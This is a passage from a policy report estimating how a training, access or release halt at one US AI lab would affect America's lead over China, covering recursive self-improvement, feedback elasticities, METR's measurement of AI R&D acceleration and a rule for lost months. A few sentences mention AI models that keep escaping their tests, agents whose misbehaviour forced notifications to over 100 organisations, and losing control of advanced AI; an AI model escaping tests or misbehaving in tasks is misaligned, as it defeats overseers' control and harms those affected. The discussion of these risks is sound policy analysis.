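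Contracts with several suppliers protect against the widest range of halts, but only if the second model is already approved and working. The Pentagon had four contracts in 2025 and still depended on Claude. Michael later called that dependence a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic. It would have been better to run Maven on two models from the start, with staff who had practised on both. That would have meant paying for two sets of tests and keeping two sets of prompts up to date.

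Even if a department has two suppliers, the government can restrict both at once, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI in late June. A department with contracts at both companies would have kept their older models, but it would have had the newest ones only if it was among the few approved users.

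## Whether AI-driven research makes a lost lead unrecoverable

The losses counted so far are fixed. A two-month setback leaves the United States two months worse off, and it could make up for that with a good year later on. This may stop being true once AI systems do much of the research on their own successors, because the country in front would then also improve faster.

*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), a Washington Post column, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, as saying that with AI, "if you've fallen behind, it's impossible for you to ever catch up". Thiessen contrasts this with the Cold War, when a country that was behind in missiles could build more of them. Brose was arguing against slowing down in general, and his company sells AI-driven defence systems. But if he is right, even a short halt at one lab could be disastrous,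 provided the country's lead depends on that lab.

### How a lead could feed on itself

Recursive self-improvement usually means AI that designs and builds its own successors without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as neither achieved nor inevitable. The argument that leads compound does not require full autonomy, since a lab gains an advantage as soon as its models make its researchers noticeably faster.

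Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, has studied the extreme case of AI-driven research. He thinks perhaps only a few dozen people make the biggest AI discoveries today, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A lab whose models matched those people could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation of models could design the next. Davidson thinks capabilities might then grow a thousandfold in a year.

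Anthropic applies the idea to countries in its paper *2028*. A lab with more compute can run more experiments and so finds better algorithms, and the effect gets stronger as models take over more of the research. The company thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the country and its allies act now to stop Chinese labs from evading export controls and distilling American models. It also thinks 2026 may prove to have been America's chance to pull far ahead, but it warns against seeing the competition as a race with a finish line.

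Catching up probably becomes "impossible", as Brose puts it, only if the leader uses its advantage against its rivals. As an example of how this might begin, Anthropic says Beijing could have used Mythos Preview to break further into critical American infrastructure if a Chinese lab had built the model first. A government with a large enough lead might also sabotage a rival's training runs, and the rival might then never catch up.

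### Two labs, three months apart

Suppose lab A has reached 15 points on an invented scale of capability, and lab B, three months behind, has reached 10. If progress is constant, both gain 5 points every three months. If better models speed up progress, each lab gains half its current level every three months.

| Month | A, constant | B, constant | Gap | A, rising | B, rising | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
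| 0 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 22.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 33.8 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| 9 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 12 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 75.9 | 50.6 | 25.3 |

If progress accelerates, the gap in points grows fivefold in a year. But B still reaches each of A's levels three months after A did, so the lead in time stays at three months.

If A stops for six months at the start, it resumes three months behind B instead of three months ahead, whether speed is constant or rising. Feedback makes this six-month loss larger in points, but it doesn't make it permanent. If A then raised its rate of gain by a fifth, it would catch up with B after 15 months at constant speed and after about 19 at rising speed. A would have no chance of catching up only if the feedback were strong enough to keep even the percentage growth rate rising, or if B held A back.

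Copying counteracts the feedback. If B can also copy half of A's lead every three months, both labs gain 7.5 points in the first three months and the gap stays at 5. In general, the gap is multiplied every three months by 1 + a − c, where a is the extra progress a lab gets from each point it already has (0.5 in the example) and c is the share of the gap that the follower can copy. The gap grows if a is larger than c, stays fixed if they are equal, and shrinks if c is larger.

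A gap that stays fixed in months can still be very serious. If capabilities grew a thousandfold in a year at a steady rate, they would grow 5.6-fold in three months, and a lab three months behind would have less than a fifth of the leader's capability. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, even as AI takes over AI research. Chinese spies steal American methods and finished models, but China never quite closes the gap.

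### What changes when other American labs keep working

Now suppose A is American, B is Chinese, and the American runner-up is five months ahead of B. If A stops for good, the runner-up's lead over B in points still grows faster and faster, as A's would have. Compounding favours the United States as long as one American lab is ahead of China and that lab's models are speeding up its own research.

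So the argument counts against halting A only if A is the only American lab in the feedback loop, or if its American rivals are so far behind that B can pass them. Neither seems to be true now. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run models that write code had grown a hundredfold in six months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI also says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. On public scores, the runner-up was less than two months behind the leader in September.

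A large hidden lead is the main exception. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models for internal use, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. If these models speed up Anthropic's research in a way that OpenAI's models can't match, halting Anthropic would set the United States back more than public scores suggest.

A Chinese lab would also have to overtake the remaining American labs, and the methods that have kept it close help less with that. A panellist in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* said distillation "keeps you behind" and thought the US lead might be around 18 months without it. A Chinese lab that drew level would have no better model to copy, and China has about a sixteenth of America's compute. According to Mint's *AI race*, Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese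 AI is even advanced enough to face the risks that American companies are debating. Beijing's latest safety framework does warn that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend", so the government is at least watching the feedback loop.

It is harder to tell whether compute limits the loop. AI systems doing research would need chips for their experiments, just as human researchers do, and some better algorithms help only in bigger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second point with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the lab gets more chips.

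If compute limits AI-driven research, the lead depends largely on chips, and the United States has most of them whether or not one lab is using its share. If compute isn't the limit, a lab with few chips could gain a large lead over everyone else, and China's chip shortage would protect the US lead much less. Brose's fear is most plausible in this second case, but the AI Futures Project estimates that a thousand times the talent brings only 25 times the speed, which counts against it.

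### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to calculate whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the lab's staff and chips stayed constant. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of its elasticities, and an elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1, the effect fades.

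On the available data, the condition is 1 × r × 6.5 > 1. The first number is the return to research. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into improving them have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort has produced roughly 1% more efficiency. The 6.5 is how many ECI points a model gains when its developer multiplies training compute by about 2.7. The unknown, r, is how much one more ECI point increases research effort, and it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

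The best estimate of r is about 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive and on Claude's gain of 16 ECI points since early 2025. At that value, each point would lead to only about 0.6 of another. The economists conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops appear to be getting stronger. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they still could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

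The same threshold determines whether the gap left by a lost lead shrinks or grows. On this model, if two labs have equal staff and chips and the loop is below the threshold, the lab that is behind improves faster because it still has the easier discoveries to make. A lab set back three months would gradually regain some of the points it lost.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he estimates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger. The disagreement may be mostly about how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would put r at only 2 to 4% and make the loop about three and a half to seven times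 too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range.

Naam's main reason is diminishing returns. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

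Evidence from inside a lab points the other way. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its research and development. The two findings are compatible, because even if Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

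METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

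The doubling is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

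Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts partly by saying the details could serve as "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If a written description is enough to help rivals speed up, they could catch up, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a lost lead is unrecoverable.

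METR's result is still a good reason to take compounding more seriously than the September estimates suggested, but it does not show that the threshold has been passed. Compute was still growing, though no faster than before, and a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth. The acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may speed up in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, well before it does in messier work.

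### If the halted lab's systems are unsafe

People who worry about AI safety draw the opposite conclusion from the same dynamics. If a lab's models help to build their successors, a fault in one generation could affect the next, and people have less time to notice it. Davidson calls the period of fastest progress the one "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that after METR's findings, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

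In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that the case for racing contradicts itself. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, he asks, why assume that the United States would still control it? An irreversible lead would be of little use to a country that had lost control of its most advanced AI system.

The usual answer is that less careful labs would catch up, as Scott Alexander says of lone pauses in general. Anthropic argues in *2028* that a close race with China would push companies on both sides to release models with fewer safety checks.

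This answer is a strong argument against stopping a careful lab as a general precaution, but a much weaker one when the danger is particular to the halted lab, such as models that keep escaping from its tests. Feedback also increases both the harm and the benefit of a halt. When progress is twice as fast, a three-month halt gives up twice as much new capability, but it also spares safety staff from having to deal with that capability during those months.

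Anthropic's own safety rules could soon become relevant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What to measure

The most useful number is r, the gain in research effort from one more ECI point. A lab could estimate it by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much research they complete. A result consistently above 15% would mean the loop had passed the threshold, if the other two numbers in the formula had not changed. Cunningham and colleagues also want labs to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances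 AI produces.

For the balance with China, the gaps between labs matter more than the speed of any one lab. If feedback were the only cause, the leader's advantage would widen in points but stay about the same in months. It would be more serious if the advantage also kept growing in months, because the followers would then be progressing more slowly than the leader had at the same level. A halt would provide another test, since a lab that stopped for six weeks and was three months further behind a year later would have lost more ground than the six weeks themselves account for.

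Public scores would reveal such changes late, because they leave out unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, looking only at public models, one can argue that progress has not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. Outside evaluators therefore need to see internal scores from several labs, but METR has so far published such an assessment only for Anthropic. On the public ECI, the gaps between the leading American labs were not widening in late October.

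## Estimating the cost of a halt of two weeks, three months or a year

As long as the leading American labs stay this close together, what the United States loses when one of them stops training depends mainly on how long the halt lasts and how many months the runner-up trails. Nearly all published estimates concern a slowdown of the whole American industry, so the rule below is this report's own estimate. Readers who doubt an input can substitute another number and recalculate.

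### The rule

Let D be the length of a training halt and s the runner-up gap, both in months, and suppose that all labs normally progress at the same steady pace. When the leading lab stops, its best model is s months ahead of anything another American lab has. For the next s months that model remains the country's best, so the American frontier stands still and loses a month every month. Then the runner-up passes it, and the frontier moves again at its usual speed, s months late. If the halt ends before the runner-up arrives, the lab picks up where it stopped and the country has lost only D. In both cases:

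loss = the smaller of D and s

In September 2026, the leading US lab's lead over the US runner-up, s, was about 1.7 months, going by ECI scores. A two-week halt would therefore have shortened the seven-month US lead over China by half a month. A halt of three months or a year would have shortened it by 1.7 months, to 5.3, because the runner-up would have overtaken the halted lab after 1.7 months.

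The country may well lose less than this. The halted lab may have a finished model to release in the meantime, as OpenAI had with GPT-6 Astra, and over a year another American lab would quite likely have taken first place anyway. If the halted lab isn't in front, the country loses nothing on this measure while the leader keeps working. But it then has a weaker lab to take the leader's place, so it would lose more if the leader were halted later.

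In an access halt, the public frontier instead falls by s months at once, because customers have to use the runner-up's model, and stays there until the withdrawn models return. If the lab kept developing during the halt, the country then recovers all s months. In a release delay, the public frontier slips gradually, as in a training halt, and recovers when the lab releases its model.

The gap between American labs has sometimes been wider. After OpenAI released o1 at the end of 2024, another American lab took 104 days, or 3.4 months, to pass it. With s at 3.4, a three-month halt shortens the US lead by three months, and a year-long halt shortens it by 3.4 months, half of today's lead. The 3.4-month figure slightly overstates the loss, because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come within a point of o1 a month before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it, according to Epoch AI's scores.

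Under this rule, China catches up only if D and s both reach seven months. The nearest recent case is OpenAI's o3, which no other American lab clearly surpassed for seven months. But xAI's Grok 4 had matched it after twelve weeks and was slightly ahead in one edition of Epoch AI's scores. A lab that kept a much stronger model in-house would also raise s, and outsiders would learn of it late.

### If rivals change pace

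So far the other American labs have carried on at full speed. Suppose instead that they slow down by a share q. The runner-up then takes longer to arrive, and the frontier keeps losing ground after it does:

loss = the smaller of D and s + qD

If rivals slow by 25%, a year-long halt shortens the lead by 1.7 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.7 months. If they stop altogether, the halt is national, q is 1 and the loss is D. The table shows the months lost from a lead of about seven months, without subtracting any time China also loses.

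| Length of halt | Rivals keep pace, s = 1.7 | Rivals keep pace, s = 3.4 | Rivals slow by a quarter, s = 1.7 | Rivals slow by a quarter, s = 3.4 | Every American lab stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three months | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One year | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 12.0 |

The 6.4 figure shows that halting one lab for a year would use up nearly all of the American lead if that lab were unusually far ahead and its rivals slowed down. With the smaller gap of September 2026, rivals would have to slow by 44% for a year before the American lead disappeared.

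In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If the same relation holds between American labs, a rival would have to give up more than 40% of its research compute to slow its research by even 25%. A company seems unlikely to do that for a year just because a competitor had stopped, unless the government ordered it to.

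Rivals might also speed up. If taking over some of the halted lab's chips gave the runner-up 30% more research compute, it would progress about 14% faster by the same relation. Over a year it would gain 0.14 × 12 = 1.7 months, enough to cancel the whole loss. But the runner-up would need the extra chips from the first day, which is unlikely because of leases and incompatible hardware. The calculation is therefore mainly useful as a reminder that q can be negative, and less so as a forecast.

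### The allowance for China's losses

Chinese labs learn from American models, so an American setback eventually slows them too. If distillation closes half of the gap, as the Institute for Progress estimates, Chinese labs are set back by up to half as much as the American frontier. A year-long halt then shortens the US lead by 0.9 to 1.7 months if rivals keep pace, and by 2.4 to 4.7 months if they slow by a quarter.

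The recent crackdown on distillation is some evidence that this allowance is more than theoretical. In The Business Times article, people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards at American labs have slowed both companies. Moonshot disputes part of the premise. In July it told China's National Business Daily that Kimi K3's gains came from changes in the model's architecture.

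Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the loss of American outputs to first affect post-training, the stage in which a lab refines a model it has already built. He told the US broadcaster Voice of America that Chinese labs would notice the loss soonest in the releases between their flagships (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). An American halt could therefore begin to affect Chinese releases within months. Two weeks is too short, and after three months most of the effect would probably be yet to come.

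For a one-lab halt, the allowance should be near the low end of the range, because Chinese labs can keep copying the other American labs. They would still lose the chance to copy or steal whatever the halted lab would have invented. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a slowdown of all American labs would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

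### What the halted lab loses

The country's loss stops growing once the runner-up takes the lead, but the halted lab keeps falling behind. After a year without training, it would be twelve months behind its own plans and about ten months behind the runner-up. If Chinese labs kept their pace, the best of them would pass the halted lab after seven months and be five months ahead by the end of the year. A chief executive who says that a year's halt would let China win could therefore be right about his own company, even if he is wrong about the country.

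Restarting takes extra time. After its two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI held back its largest run for at least ten more days. A similar delay would stretch a two-week halt to over three weeks for the largest run and raise the national loss from 0.5 to about 0.8 months. In a longer halt, a slow restart would add nothing to the national loss, because the runner-up would already have overtaken the halted lab. It would still badly hurt the lab itself, whose customers would wait 15 months between models if a three-month training run followed a year's halt.

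A restarted lab could quickly make up some of its deficit by copying what its rivals had proved during the halt. No one knows how much of a ten-month deficit it could recover in, say, half a year, because no leading lab has stopped for long enough for anyone to find out.

Evidence on whether staff would stay is nearly as thin. The labs kept their researchers during the 2026 pauses, and moving people to other work, as Irving proposes, should keep most of them for a few weeks or months. It is much less likely to keep researchers for a year if they joined to build the world's most capable model and have to watch competitors do it.

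The nearest parallel to a long halt is in China, where new limits on rented chips could stall whole companies. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that one Shanghai investor fears engineers will move to jobs that offer more computing power or leave the country. If an American lab were halted, engineers who left in search of computing power would mostly join other American companies, so their departures could cripple the lab but would do much less harm to the country.

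The Chinese parallel also shows that labs without another source of income would run short of money. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and need new models to raise funds. "Stalling out is an existential risk" for companies like these, Ivan Su of the financial-services firm Morningstar told Hindustan Times. Tencent is under less pressure because its games and advertising businesses cover its costs. Its president, Martin Lau, admitted to analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late.

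Google and Meta, like Tencent, have older businesses that could probably pay for a year without training. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business, but they earn far more than the Chinese start-ups, and their subscriptions would continue during a training halt. The halt might reduce their spending for a while if they could get out of some of their chip contracts.

Moonshot's release schedule gives a rough idea of how long investors will wait between major models. The company released them in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and evidently raised money at that pace. By that standard, a halt of two weeks would go unnoticed and one of three months would be uncomfortable. A lab halted for a year would miss two rounds of releases, which could force a company like Anthropic to sell itself or accept much worse terms from investors. The comparison understates the harm to American labs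 in one way, because their customers expect a new flagship model every two or three months.

Customers would probably leave more slowly than the lab's ranking fell. During a training halt they would keep the product they have, with little reason to switch until a rival's model was clearly better, after about s months. Some would then switch within hours, while others would take as long as the Pentagon, which needed seven months to stop using Claude even under orders. Most of the commercial loss would therefore come after the country's loss in capability had stopped growing.

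A halt with no announced end is worse for the lab than for the country. Suppose a halt is equally likely to last one month or five. The country then loses either 1.0 or 1.7 months, an average of 1.35. It loses 1.7 months if everyone knows the halt will last three, so by this rule uncertainty slightly reduces the national loss. But the rule covers only models, not how people react to an unknown end date. Researchers who might be idle for five months will start answering recruiters in the first month, and investors will assume the worst until they are told otherwise.

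Those reactions add to the national loss only to the extent that people and money leave AI altogether or go abroad. A regulator could limit the reactions by setting a review date and publishing what the lab has to fix. Irving's version also has an end condition, but no date.

The rule leaves out some effects that favour the halt. Parrack argues that slower work could prevent failures that set a lab back. He estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by "weeks to months". The company has also had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a three-month halt prevented another such episode, the lab could recover a good part of that time.

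A halted lab could also use the time to protect its models against theft, since a spy who copied the weights could erase any lead overnight. Neither benefit is certain. Parrack assumes that slowing down is wise on safety grounds, and nobody has shown that a steadier pace would have prevented OpenAI's setbacks. A lab forced to stop might just as easily rush when it resumed work.

### Compared with slowing every lab

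ChinaTalk's analysis of a national slowdown is the most useful comparison because it separates two policies. Restricting what labs may use, such as compute or AI systems that do research, would erase "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it. Making labs hold finished models back for longer would roughly preserve the true gap, which includes unreleased models, and might even widen it. The analysis gives only the direction and rough size of these effects, so the one-lab figures can't be subtracted from them.

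In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project propose that labs publish audited accounts of how they use their compute and then move most of it away from making models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that work at 15% of their compute from January 2027 would delay by about a year an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI-driven research makes progress extremely fast.

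If every American lab were delayed by a year and Chinese labs kept their pace, the United States would lose its whole lead and China would end up five months ahead. If Chinese labs lost half as much time as American ones, the United States would stay ahead by about a month. These estimates are crude because Larsen and Dean calculated their figure for a future event, not for the gap between the countries, and they say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. Still, the estimated delay from halting one lab is much smaller. By the rule, a year-long stop at OpenAI in September 2026 would have caused a delay of at most 1.7 months if its rivals had kept working, although a complete stop is much harsher for the lab than a cap.

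Lifland and colleagues describe a stopgap closer to the last column of the table, in which the government orders every company to stop improving its models and use all of its compute to serve customers. They think the government could do this already, with little preparation. No runner-up could then take over, so a three-month halt would set the United States back three months, before any allowance for China.

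A short stop of this kind still leaves most of the lead. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, makes this argument about a one-month slowdown coordinated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He withdrew a supporting forecast after another user pointed out that he had misremembered it, but the correction included better evidence than the original post. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on the ECI when it came out on 23 October, exactly six months after an American model first passed that level. No stronger Chinese model had come out by early December, so the gap had grown to over seven months, and losing one month would leave more than six.

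Parrack is more optimistic about a national slowdown than the rule implies. He puts the national compute advantage at nine to one, lower than the Institute for Progress's sixteen to one, but still thinks the United States could spend twice as much compute on research as China, extend its lead and have plenty left over for safety. If he is right, the loss from either kind of halt is temporary, because American labs can regain ground whenever they choose to speed up. But American labs have had far more compute than Chinese ones for years, and their lead has mostly stayed between four and nine months.

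A one-lab halt should set the United States back less than a national halt of the same length and severity, because other US labs, with most of the country's chips and engineers, would keep building. The difference is largest in long halts. In the first few weeks there is no difference, because the runner-up hasn't yet caught up with the halted lab and the US frontier stands still either way.

Release delays are an exception, because Chinese labs lose very little when only one American lab holds its models back. Such a delay can shrink the public gap between the countries by up to s, while a delay shared by every lab might leave the gap about the same. A regulator who wanted longer safety tests without helping China might do better to require them of every lab.

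### Where estimates go wrong

Halting one lab for a year would set the United States back twelve months only if every other American lab also stopped, or if the halted lab had been a year ahead of them. The most common mistake is to assume that the loss equals the length of the halt. Sacks's line that "every month counts", which 80,000 Hours quotes as a simple statement of the case against slowing down, easily leads to this mistake. Applied to one lab, it implies that a year's halt would put China five months ahead.

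A lab under a training halt could shift much of its research compute to serving customers, so it would be a mistake to count its chips as lost. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%, while the idle share stays at 7%.

Even if the chips did stand idle, their loss shouldn't be added to the 1.7 months from the rule. Idling a quarter of American compute would mean a loss of about 1.3 months on the Institute for Progress's scale, but the 1.7 months already includes the models those chips would have trained.

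Lost revenue is also a poor measure of how a halt would affect the balance between the two countries. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose money in a slowdown, but doubts that the money would necessarily go to Chinese labs. If only one lab halted, its American competitors could take the sales. Revenue also doesn't track capability closely. China's leading labs earn a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, but their models are only about seven months behind. If a halted lab lost $10 billion in sales to another American lab, its shareholders would be much poorer, but the country would still have the same chips and nearly the same engineers.
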